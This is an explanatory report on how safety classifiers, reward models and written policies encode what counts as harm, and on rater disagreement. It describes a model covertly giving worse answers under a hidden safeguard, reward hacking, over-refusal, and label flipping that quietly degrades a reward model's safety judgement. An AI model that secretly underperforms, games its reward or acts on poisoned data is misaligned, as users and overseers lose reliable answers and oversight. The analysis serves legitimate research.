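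This seems to contradict Dai and colleagues' finding that a classifier worked poorly as a cost. But Pandit and colleagues also changed the training data and the penalty, and they built their classifier on a different model, one that had already been safety-trained as a chatbot. They leave separating these effects to future work. Their result shows that a classifier can work as a cost, but not that labels alone are better than labels with comparisons.

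The "certifiable" in the paper's title refers to a proof that a large enough λ keeps the average cost within a chosen distance of the limit, which is a weaker guarantee than the word may suggest. If the highest possible reward is 10 and the allowed excess is 0.1, λ has to be at least 100. In practice, the team chose a moderate λ by experiment and found that even a value of 30 made many answers less helpful. The guarantee also covers only the average cost that the classifier assigns, so it doesn't protect against an individual dangerous answer or an error by the classifier.

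### Rules inside the reward

OpenAI moved more of the standard back into text. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues divided good behaviour into small statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or that it judges the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward combines these probabilities with the score of a reward model trained for helpfulness:

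reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is the probability that a statement is true, and each w is that statement's weight. The team wrote the statements and described which kinds of answer were ideal, acceptable or unacceptable. It then fitted the weights to a small set of machine-written answers ranked according to those descriptions.

This is another way to get a graded reward from verdicts, because the sum can take many values even if every probability is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a refusal gains 1 point for a short apology and loses 2 for judging the user. A refusal that apologises without judging scores 1, and one that does both scores −1, although a safety classifier would probably label both "safe". The method scored 97.1 on a measure that combined avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

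Later that year, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI went further in *Deliberative Alignment* by teaching the chatbot the policy text itself. A model receives a prompt together with the relevant harm policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and writes an answer. A second model that can also read the policy grades the results, and the team keeps the good ones. The team then trains the chatbot on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so the chatbot has to learn to recall the rules. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the second model's grades serve as the reward. The second model doesn't see the chatbot's reasoning at this stage, because the team wanted to avoid training the chatbot to write reasoning that merely looks good.

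This training teaches the chatbot to remember and apply a written policy, including in cases the policy doesn't spell out. But editing the policy has no effect on a trained chatbot until OpenAI trains it again. OpenAI has since added safe-completion training, which rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the policy.

### A reward model that reads the harm policy

The Configurable Safety Reward Model, which Jiang and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, tries to produce a verdict and a reward from the same number. It is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that reads a conversation, the chatbot's last answer and a harm policy, and gives probabilities to "safe" and "unsafe". The logarithm of their ratio is the score:

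score = log [P(safe) / P(unsafe)]

A score above zero means "safe", so it works as a verdict. Training also shapes the distances between scores so that the scores work as a reward.

To teach the model to follow unfamiliar policies, the team altered the policies attached to existing conversations. For each conversation, a reasoning model wrote one new category that would make the answer unsafe and one related category that wouldn't. The team randomly added these categories to the policy and removed existing ones. For example, an answer that recommends a glass of wine is safe under most policies, but adding a ban on mentions of alcohol makes it unsafe. Llama Guard's training had no examples of this kind.

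To teach the model about severity, the team created stricter and more lenient versions of the same category. For instance, a language model listed kinds of violent content and ranked them by severity. It then wrote one guideline that banned only the worst kind, such as severed limbs, another that banned the worst two, and so on. The same answer should score lower under a stricter guideline.

Language models don't always write what they are asked to, so the team tested each pair of guidelines. It kept a pair only if it could be 95 percent confident that more than 95 percent of the conversations a classifier flagged under the lenient guideline would also be flagged under the strict one. That takes at least 59 flagged conversations, even with no exceptions. Still, when two of the researchers checked 100 of the remaining pairs, they agreed with the intended order for only 85 percent.

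The training loss has two parts. One is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The other is a Bradley-Terry penalty on the two guidelines:

loss = −log P(correct label) + γ × [−log σ(score under lenient − score under strict − m)]

The team set γ, the weight of the second part, to 0.1, and m, a minimum gap between the scores, to 0. (The published formula subtracts the lenient score from the strict one. That would teach the model the opposite of what the team describes, so it is probably a misprint.)

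Suppose the model gives an answer a 0.6 probability of being safe under the lenient guideline and 0.3 under the strict one. The log-odds scores are 0.41 and −0.85, so the verdict changes from safe to unsafe. The difference is 1.25, and the Bradley-Terry penalty is 0.25. Unlike most preference comparisons, this one varies the standard rather than the answer. It needs no human rater, although the team also trained the model on 83,000 ordinary comparisons from Safe RLHF.

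### How well the combination works

The team compared the model with several classifiers and with the original Llama 3.1 8B. The figures below are percentages or F1 scores out of 100, except calibration error, which is in percentage points (lower is better).

| Model | CoSApien F1 | CoSApien calibration error | DynaBench F1 | XSTest F1 | OR-Bench F1 | Safer answer chosen, Safe RLHF pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
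| Configurable Safety Reward Model | 94.6 | 7.6 | 75.8 | 94.1 | 83.1 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.4 | 16.9 | 73.4 | 90.5 | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.0 | 16.9 | 13.1 | 83.6 | 78.4 | 59.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.9 | 15.6 | 38.2 | 83.1 | 64.4 | 59.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 85.9 | 17.7 | 66.4 | 91.8 | 46.9 | not tested |

CoSApien and DynaBench test whether a model can follow custom policies that it hasn't seen in training. The new model leads by a wide margin on CoSApien, but that test has only 200 prompts. On DynaBench, it scores only 2.4 points higher than the ordinary language model it started from. A version trained without either kind of altered policy scored 66.8 on DynaBench, below the starting model. Ordinary safety training thus seems to have made the model worse at following unusual rules, and adding the altered policies seems to have more than reversed that loss.

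The new model's probabilities were also more reliable on CoSApien. On BeaverTails, which it had trained on, its calibration error was 1.7 points, compared with 9.2 for ShieldGemma. On a third test set, WildGuardMix, ShieldGemma's error was slightly lower, at 4.2 points against 4.7.

XSTest and OR-Bench test whether chatbots refuse too much, so the team adapted them by putting the word "Sure" in front of each prompt and asking the models to classify the combined text as if a chatbot had written it. The results therefore show that the new model is less easily misled by alarming words, but not how often a chatbot trained on its scores would refuse.

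The last column bears most directly on whether a verdict can serve as a reward. Llama Guard 3 identified the safer of two answers only 59.4 percent of the time, when guessing would get 50 percent. The new model scored 76.3 percent, but it had trained on this dataset and Llama Guard had not. Strictness training seems to matter too. A version with it but no new categories scored 76.6 percent, which fell to 66.1 percent when it was removed.

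The model doesn't follow its written policy completely. It labeled answers that broke a single rule "unsafe" 84.3 percent of the time when the policy contained that rule. Deleting the rule lowered this by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with explicit permission lowered it by 70.8 points. A developer who wants to allow something therefore has to say so in the policy, because the model still enforces many common rules that the policy leaves out.

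It also behaves unpredictably when a policy contradicts itself. It flagged 94.6 percent of violent answers when the policy banned violent content, 0.6 percent when the policy allowed it, and 31.9 percent when the policy did both. With a contradictory policy on financial crime, it flagged 82.9 percent of answers in that category.

### Training a chatbot on the score

Jiang and colleagues then used the scores to train a chatbot, Mistral 7B, for five settings with different harm policies, including a game studio, a language-learning company and a publisher of children's books for Arab readers. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a useless refusal and a helpful but dangerous answer both got a low reward. In a sum like Sparrow's, a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on the other.

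The team tried two training methods. Reward distillation is a relative of DPO that teaches the chatbot to reproduce the differences between the rewards of paired answers. REINFORCE++ is a form of reinforcement learning in which the chatbot keeps writing new answers. These are averages over the five settings:

| Source of the safety score | Distillation: safety | Distillation: helpfulness | Distillation: combined | REINFORCE++: safety | REINFORCE++: helpfulness | REINFORCE++: combined |
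|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Configurable Safety Reward Model | 0.88 | 4.30 | 3.67 | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.70 | 4.83 | 3.31 | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |

With REINFORCE++, the new model produced safer and more helpful chatbots than Llama Guard did in every setting. This is good evidence that a classifier's verdicts make a poorer reward than scores trained for the purpose. The Llama Guard results for the game studio and the language-learning company are identical to the last digit, so one of them may be a copying error. But the new model also leads in the other three settings, so the conclusion doesn't depend on these two results.

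The comparison with the original Llama model is less clear. REINFORCE++ produced safer chatbots in all five settings when Llama supplied the safety score, but those chatbots were much less helpful, often because they refused too much. The new model gets a higher combined score because helpfulness counts for a lot in it. A company that cares mainly about preventing harm might reasonably prefer the chatbot trained with Llama.

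The researchers acknowledge that the language models that wrote the new policies may have passed on their own biases. Most of the results come from one base model, although a smaller Qwen model showed similar trends. They did not study reward hacking, in which a chatbot exploits flaws in its reward, and better calibration on ordinary answers doesn't rule it out. A chatbot could, for instance, learn to satisfy the wording of a rule while still giving the user what the rule was meant to prevent.

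## Whose judgement of harm does each method record?

A safety classifier records the judgement of the few people who write its list of harms and of the labellers who then decide which conversations fall under it. Meta's own experts did the labelling for Llama Guard. A reward model records the judgement of raters, who choose between answers without first having to agree on a definition of harm. Training combines their choices into one score.

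The number of raters can be small. Roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80 percent of Bai and colleagues' comparison data. The team then kept working with people who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations. It didn't select them for agreement with its own researchers, which it measured only afterwards. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI chose them partly for their ability to spot harmful outputs and their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups.

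Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) employed more than 70 crowdworkers, all with at least a college-level education and good English, to build the public safety dataset in *BeaverTails*. The researchers acknowledge that the workers' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data.

### How often do raters agree?

In BeaverTails, the same crowdworkers made both kinds of judgement. As in Safe RLHF, they labelled each answer safe or unsafe under 14 categories of harm, which is the kind of label used to train a classifier, and then ranked the answers.

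| Judgement | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---:|
| Safe or unsafe (Ji and colleagues) | Crowdworkers | 81.7% |
| Which answer is less harmful (Ji and colleagues) | Crowdworkers | 60.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful (Ji and colleagues) | Crowdworkers | 62.4% |
| Which answer is better (InstructGPT) | Contractors who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| Which answer is better (Bai and colleagues) | Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers | About 63% |

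Two people flipping coins would agree half the time, so 60.9 percent agreement on the harmlessness rankings is not much better than chance. About 55 percent of the safety labels were "unsafe", and two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree about 51 percent of the time. Actual agreement on the safety labels was roughly 63 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, compared with only 22 percent for the harmlessness rankings.

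Part of the gap arises because it is harder to say which of two bad answers is worse than to say that both are bad. Ji and colleagues required workers to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, so most of the disagreement over rankings was probably about pairs of answers with the same label.

High agreement on labels doesn't show that people share a standard. The labellers had 14 definitions to follow, and a quality control team in regular contact with the researchers re-evaluated their labels. Labellers who follow the same instructions will agree more often, even if they would have written different instructions themselves.

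Raters still often disagree in newer work. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 people assess how well 900 chatbot answers supported human agency, which is a different subject from safety but also requires judgement. On an agreement measure where 1 is perfect, individual raters scored 0.32 against the average of the other raters, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.58 against the human average. The researchers reviewed cases where o3 and the crowdworkers disagreed and tended to side with o3, perhaps because the crowdworkers lacked knowledge or time. Some apparent differences in values may therefore result from haste.

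### Six against four

Suppose ten raters compare two jokes that a chatbot wrote for a wedding speech. Only joke A plays on a stereotype about a religious minority. Six raters prefer A because they find it funnier. The other four, who all belong to that minority, prefer B.

If six of ten annotators prefer response A to response B and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the training data records that A is better, just as it would if all ten had agreed. If the developer keeps all ten comparisons, the reward model learns that A has a 60 percent chance of winning. This preserves the size of the minority but not who was in it. The 60 percent figure is wrong for both groups, since one always prefers A and the other never does. Best-of-N sampling would still pick A over B every time.

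A majority label has the same effect on a classifier. If the four call joke A unsafe and the six call it safe, the label is "safe", and changing the threshold later can't recover the four votes. A classifier trained on the individual votes could learn to score the joke 0.4, and a cautious developer could then block it by setting the threshold at 0.3.

A reward model doesn't always rank answers as the majority of raters would. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, use a theorem showing that, when raters want different things, Bradley-Terry training with unlimited data produces scores that rank answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

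In a third answer, C, the chatbot refuses to write a joke. The six rank the answers A, B, C. The four prefer a refusal to the stereotype, so they rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share preferring it to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---:|
| A, the stereotype | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B, the other joke | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C, the refusal | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind and six out of ten people still prefer A to B. The outcome depends on which other answers were in the comparisons, and the raters didn't choose those.

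### Differences between groups

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied how much safety ratings vary by collecting far more ratings per conversation than the usual three to five. They had 123 Americans, recruited to balance age and racial groups, rate each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They then removed 19 raters for careless work. The other 104 answered 16 questions per conversation about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of company policy. A "yes" to any question counted as rating the conversation unsafe. Raters in the United States and India rated a companion set of 990 conversations.

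The conversations can be hard to judge. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate people's answers, reproduces one from the larger set. The user says they are fine, and the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." A rater could find this considerate or cold, and has to decide whether it is unsafe for any reason.

In the smaller set, just over 60 percent of ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure". If a third of people consider a conversation unsafe, a random panel of three would have a majority for "unsafe" about 26 percent of the time. With an ordinary number of raters, the label would therefore depend heavily on which raters were chosen.

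Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic traits influenced ratings more than others. Groups also differed in how much their own members agreed. Latine raters were the most consistent on a standard measure of reliability. White raters agreed the most, and multiracial raters the least, when measured by the share who picked the most popular rating. The two measures can rank groups differently because reliability measures usually correct for chance. Members of a group that rates almost everything safe will often agree, but they would also often agree by chance.

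The largest difference in the paper is between the crowd and the experts. Google's in-house safety specialists, who also write guidelines for raters, labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 percent of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30 percent of all the conversations, and the reverse happened in 4 percent. A classifier trained on the experts' labels would be much stricter than one trained on the crowd's, even with the same list of harms.

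These results don't show which raters were right. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from noise caused by mistakes, poor task design or confusing conversations. The conversations were also deliberately provocative, so raters might agree more about ordinary ones.

### Differences between countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected preferences from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, the participants talked with 21 language models and rated the answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave them no definition of a good answer and encouraged them to discuss their values and controversial subjects.

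The models' ranking varied by country or region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. One of Meta's small Llama models fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Participants picked their own topics, and samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings, so these differences probably don't come from nationality alone. But people also disagreed when they asked the same question, such as whether God exists.

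Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups of people choose one model for everyone. The model chosen by 100 white Americans seemed slightly better for the US population on average than the one chosen by a representative sample of 100, but it was worse for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model in the United States won only 45 percent of the time when participants saw it beside three others picked at random.

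PRISM measures overall preference, so it shows less about harm than DICES does. Its participants were also English speakers recruited online, disproportionately white, Western and educated. Still, refusals significantly lowered an answer's rating, which suggests a reward model trained on such ratings would discourage caution on sensitive subjects.

Before the conversations in PRISM, participants rated how important qualities such as factuality were to them. Afterwards, they rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing their favourite answer. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated. Kirk and colleagues warn that the design of the task may explain this, but if the result holds up, a written rule and a preference comparison can record different judgements even from the same person.

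### Asking the public for principles

A developer can have the public write the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study done with Anthropic's help, asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on statements by others. The team turned the winning statements into principles for Constitutional AI, but the same process could produce a harm policy for a classifier.

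To keep a majority from simply outvoting everyone else, the team sorted participants into opinion groups according to their votes, which gave two groups. It then multiplied the chance of agreement in each:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Suppose the ten raters vote on the statement "Jokes about religious minorities are fine." All six raters in the larger group agree, and all four in the smaller group disagree. The statement has 60 percent support, but its consensus score is 1 × 0 = 0, so it fails.

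This protects only minorities that are large or distinctive enough to form their own group. If 5 percent of each group object to a statement and everyone else agrees, the score is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90. The cut-off was 0.723, so the statement passes even if it would hurt everyone who objected. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI training with legal reasoning, makes the related point that the process is still a kind of majority rule.

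The developers' judgement also influenced the result in several ways. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, and they couldn't balance the sample by race. They removed most statements as duplicates, nonsense or otherwise unsuitable, which left 275. They set the cut-off so that the public's list would have 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own list. Once the list was finished, a language model determined how each principle applied to particular answers.

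The resulting chatbot showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse. But the team had no direct measure of how closely the chatbot followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test such principles, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models follow individual principles.

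### Letting each deployer decide

Since no single standard suits everyone, developers can let each company that deploys a model write its own harm policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the reward model by Jiang and colleagues work this way. A children's book publisher can then prohibit violence that a game studio allows.

Letting deployers edit the policy handles differences between services better than differences among one service's users. A deployer may know its users well, but it doesn't have to consult them, and the four raters in the joke example would still be overruled if they used a service whose owner agreed with the six. The original developer's standard can also persist, since a model such as Jiang and colleagues' can keep applying rules that the deployer has deleted.

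### Looking for a standard that everyone shares

Lin and Brown try to avoid choosing between groups. They assume that people differ in taste but agree about safety, so they treat each person's reward as a score for personal taste minus a shared penalty for anything unsafe. If the penalty is large enough, everyone will prefer any safe option to any unsafe one. For example, if taste can add or subtract at most 3 points, two answers can differ by at most 6 points in taste, so a penalty above 6 ensures that a safe answer always scores higher than an unsafe one.

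They prove that an ordinary reward model would learn this shared preference from enough data. But it would also learn the majority's taste and push a system towards that taste in new tasks where it doesn't belong. Their method infers each person's hidden taste from a set of their choices and learns a separate behaviour for each taste. All the behaviours should be safe, because everyone's choices reflect the same penalty. A second model then combines these behaviours to do a new task.

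In six simulated control tasks, such as making a robot run without breaking a speed limit, the method cut safety violations by 97 to 98 percent compared with training on the task alone. It reached about 92 percent of the task performance of a system that was given the safety rule.

The language-model test was very small, with one query, three categories of response and two artificial users, one of whom supplied 80 percent of the preferences. The system only had to choose between two given responses in two tasks. It never picked a harmful one, and its task score was 0.75. Training on the task alone gave a higher task score, 0.95, but a harm score of 0.24.

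The bigger problem is the assumption that people share a standard of safety. Lin and Brown acknowledge that they may not, and in their experiments, randomly reversing some preferences made the system less safe. The DICES ratings suggest that disagreement about safety is common. In the joke example, the six raters don't think joke A is harmful at all, so the method has no shared penalty to find and would treat the four raters' objection as a matter of taste.

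### Can people contest the standard?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than crowdworkers' opaque choices. If a published harm policy allows joke A, the four raters can quote the relevant sentence and explain what is wrong with it. If a reward model gives the joke a high score, they may not learn that anyone voted, and they have no written rule to criticize.

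One objection to written policies is that people can contest a rule only after somebody else has written it. Meta wrote Llama Guard's first list of harms, and everyone outside the company had to accept it or replace it. Preference data at least gives each rater's judgement some weight without requiring raters to win an argument or draft precise rules. When the refusal was among the answers, the four raters' choices were enough to rank joke B first.

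Developers also choose the raters whose preferences train a reward model. If 20 crowdworkers supply most of the data, the model excludes nearly everyone's judgement, just as a list of rules by 20 authors would. It is also harder for the people excluded to challenge, because it has no written rules to dispute. A written rule therefore seems the better starting point for anyone who disagrees, provided that the developer publishes it and has some reason to listen.

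A written rule can also protect people whose views most raters don't share. A ban on religious stereotypes would block joke A even if nine out of ten raters laughed at it.

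## Can outsiders inspect, test and change what counts as harm?

A ban on religious stereotypes protects people only if the system enforces it, and people outside the company may find it hard to tell whether it does. Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell a school caretaker which household cleaners must never be mixed. To challenge the refusal, she would want to read the standard of harm, trace the refusal to some part of it, check whether the system generally follows the standard, and get the standard changed if it is wrong. She may be able to do only some of these things. For example, she might find a published rule that allows safety advice about cleaners and still not know why the chatbot refused.

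### Tracing a verdict to a rule

Outsiders can most easily read the standard when a safety classifier's developer has published the harm policy. Anthropic's published classifier constitution for chemical weapons lists the composition of cleaning products as harmless, so the caretaker could tell that a classifier trained on it should have let her question through. But the constitution leaves out other things that affect the classifier's verdict, such as the labelled examples and the threshold.

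She could use Llama Guard's category code to look up the rule, but the code wouldn't explain the verdict. If she had a copy of the classifier, she could learn more by deleting that category from the list and running her question again. A change to "safe" would show that the category made a difference. If the verdict stayed "unsafe", either another rule applied or the classifier was enforcing something not on the list.

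OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models produce written reasoning, which gives an outsider more to dispute. But a model's stated reasons can leave out what determined the verdict, so the outsider would still want to change the policy or the question and see whether the verdict changes.

After Jiang and colleagues deleted a rule from the policy of their configurable reward model, the model still flagged 71.8 percent of answers that broke that rule, down from 84.3 percent. Someone who read the shortened policy and expected the model to allow these answers would have been wrong about seven times in ten.

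During training, the correct label for an answer that broke none of the listed rules was always "safe", so ambiguity about what a policy's silence means doesn't fully explain the result. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to a remaining bias toward common safety norms. These norms are in the model's weights, perhaps because the original Llama model had learned them and because most of the training conversations came with conventional rules. They still affect verdicts when the policy doesn't mention a subject, but an explicit permission overrides most of their effect.

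Somebody therefore has to test whether a classifier follows its published harm policy. Researchers with a copy of the classifier can run thousands of questions through it. Users of a hosted chatbot can usually only ask questions and see which ones it answers, without knowing whether a refusal came from the classifier or from the chatbot's own training. Readers also can't tell from the policy whether the classifier is switched on, as in the case of Anthropic's 133 million unfiltered contractor chats.

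Whoever runs the classifier can change the standard by editing the policy or retraining the classifier. The caretaker can only complain, though she can cite the policy's line about cleaning products in her complaint.

### Turning choices back into rules

If the refusal came from preference training, the caretaker has no such line to quote. She could read the instructions given to raters, but Anthropic's 2022 instructions deliberately left "harmless" undefined. She could ask the chatbot a hundred questions about cleaners and count the refusals, but she would have to rely on her own opinion to judge which were mistakes. The collection of comparisons is the closest thing to a standard, but nobody can learn much by reading 42,000 pairs of answers with no reasons attached.

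*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tries to summarise such collections in words. It reverses the procedure of Constitutional AI by starting with the raters' choices and looking for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce them as accurately as possible.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first look for how paired answers differ, then check which differences are associated with being preferred. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such lists into a few recurring patterns, finds 32 patterns in each dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a pattern is strong and describes the difference in a phrase, such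 as "refuses user's request". A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the team discards the description if the results don't match the pattern's activity.

The last step estimates how each feature affects an answer's chances:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

The feature's value is positive if A shows it more and negative if B does. Including length keeps a feature from getting credit just because it is more common in longer answers, which raters like. If β is −0.7, an increase of one standard deviation in the feature roughly halves the odds that A wins, so an even chance of winning falls to about one in three.

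The team applied this to seven public datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's 2022 set of comparisons. LMArena is a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. Community Alignment is a dataset whose answers reflect deliberately varied values.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points | How often it occurs |
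|---|---|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial subject | −14 | 20% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

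Anthropic's raters tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, while LMArena's visitors voted heavily against refusals. When Movva and colleagues examined the strongest examples, they found that many of the rejected refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and that the winning answer was often unsafe. Developers commonly mix the two datasets, which trains the reward model on contradictory judgments about harm. The raters in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, also disliked uncertainty. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that their reward model gave a higher score to a confident but wrong answer about presidential electors.

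These descriptions capture much of the standard, but not all of it. Movva and colleagues measured how well the features predict raters' choices on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data, so they achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. In Community Alignment, some raters explained their choices in writing. About 60 percent of those explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33 percent for four inactive features picked at random.

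A description can also suggest the wrong reason for a choice. In Community Alignment, raters probably rejected sustainability advice because it was irrelevant, since most prompts were about other subjects. The result could be misread as hostility to environmentalism, though three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could make the same error and mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it.

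After locating the votes against refusals, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which this feature was strongest, then trained a new reward model. The safety score on *RewardBench 2* rose from 8.9 percent, far below chance, to 46.2 percent, without a clear loss in other subjects.

Every safety question in that benchmark favors a refusal, so training a reward model to score refusals higher was almost certain to improve its results. The benchmark doesn't measure how the new reward model would score answers to a harmless question that sounds dangerous, like the caretaker's.

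The same votes also affect how the public ranks chatbots. When Movva and colleagues made the same kind of correction to LMArena's ratings, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

### Looking inside the reward model

A reward model may not learn exactly what its training data suggest. Shi and colleagues therefore applied a sparse autoencoder to the reward model's own activations. Their autoencoder separates the activations into 16,384 patterns, and they gave each one a score for how differently it behaves in chosen and rejected answers:

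score = (chosen − rejected) / (chosen + rejected + C)

"Chosen" and "rejected" are the pattern's total activity in each group of answers, and C is the average combined total over all patterns. If a pattern's totals are 90 in chosen answers and 30 in rejected ones, and C is 80, its score is 60/200, or 0.3. Without C, a pattern that appeared only once, in a chosen answer, would get the maximum score of 1.

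The 32 safety patterns are among the most lopsided, and GPT-4o rated each of them 5 out of 5 for relevance to safety. On a random sample of 500 patterns, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80 percent of the time.

This agreement concerns relevance, and a relevant pattern can still have a misleading description. The top pattern in the study, number 1472, has a score of 0.59, so it is more active in the answers that raters chose. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The pattern probably responds to answers that discuss a harm, including those that condemn it, because the literal description would mean that raters preferred harmful material.

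Shi and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the data. They used the 32 patterns to find the comparisons in which the chosen answer was most clearly the safer one, reversed those labels, and trained new reward models. These are the scores of their larger model, which has 3 billion parameters, on the first *RewardBench*:

| Labels reversed | Safety, using the patterns | Safety, random labels | Chat, using the patterns |
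|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 94.9 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 0.5% | 86.9 | 94.7 | 90.8 |
| 1% | 84.2 | 94.5 | 91.1 |
| 2.5% | 82.2 | 93.9 | 90.8 |
| 5% | 75.1 | 93.9 | 90.5 |

Reversing about 500 of the 102,000 labels, chosen using the patterns, lowered the model's safety score by eight points, while reversing ten times as many at random lowered it by one. The patterns evidently identify the comparisons that teach the model about safety. The team also used them to clean the data, by removing the comparisons that seemed to teach safety least or to work against it. Removing 4 percent raised the score to 96.5, a small gain.

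The last column is worrying for anyone checking a system from outside, because someone with access to the training data could seriously damage a reward model's judgement of harm without the damage showing in its chat score. Choosing the labels by the reward model's own scores was a much cruder attack. At 5 percent, it lowered safety to 81.1 but also the chat score to 54.5, which a developer would surely notice.

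*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model itself. GPT-4o described one of the autoencoder's patterns as representing ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and that pattern's activity rises with human approval.

None of this lets the caretaker trace why the chatbot refused her request. Shi and colleagues tested reward models but did not train a chatbot with them. Even a perfect account of the reward model would describe only what training encouraged, and the chatbot may have learned something else. To change what counts as harm, someone has to correct or replace the comparisons and train again, which an outsider can do only with public data and her own model.

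### A safeguard that users weren't supposed to notice

So far, classifiers look easier to inspect than learned preferences, but this advantage depends on the developer telling users when a safeguard has acted. In June 2026, Anthropic planned not to tell users this.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. The company announced, on page 13 of a 319-page document about the model, a safeguard against requests to help develop frontier language models, for instance by designing specialised chips or training infrastructure. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording, according to which the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, adding numbers to the model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction, or training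 a small set of extra weights. The company expected the safeguard to affect about 3 requests in 10,000, from fewer than one organisation in a thousand.

According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics worried that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities reliably or use it for research in the public interest. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote that a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". Late on Wednesday, Anthropic changed the safeguard in response to the criticism. Requests that trigger it now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice.

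*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's defence of its invisible safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. The company apologised and called this the wrong trade-off.

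The argument about probing is partly convincing, because an attacker who sees every block can keep rewording a request until a version gets through. But outsiders could not verify the claim about false positives. A researcher whose harmless question triggered the safeguard would have received a worse answer and probably blamed the model or herself.

Fable's visible safeguards also made mistakes, but people could find them. The Understanding AI article describes how, on the Wednesday after the launch, its writer asked Fable "What is protein?" and got a notice that the system had moved him to the weaker model. He could report the error, and soon afterwards the same question got a normal answer. If the safeguard had been hidden, he might have seen only a rather poor explanation of protein.

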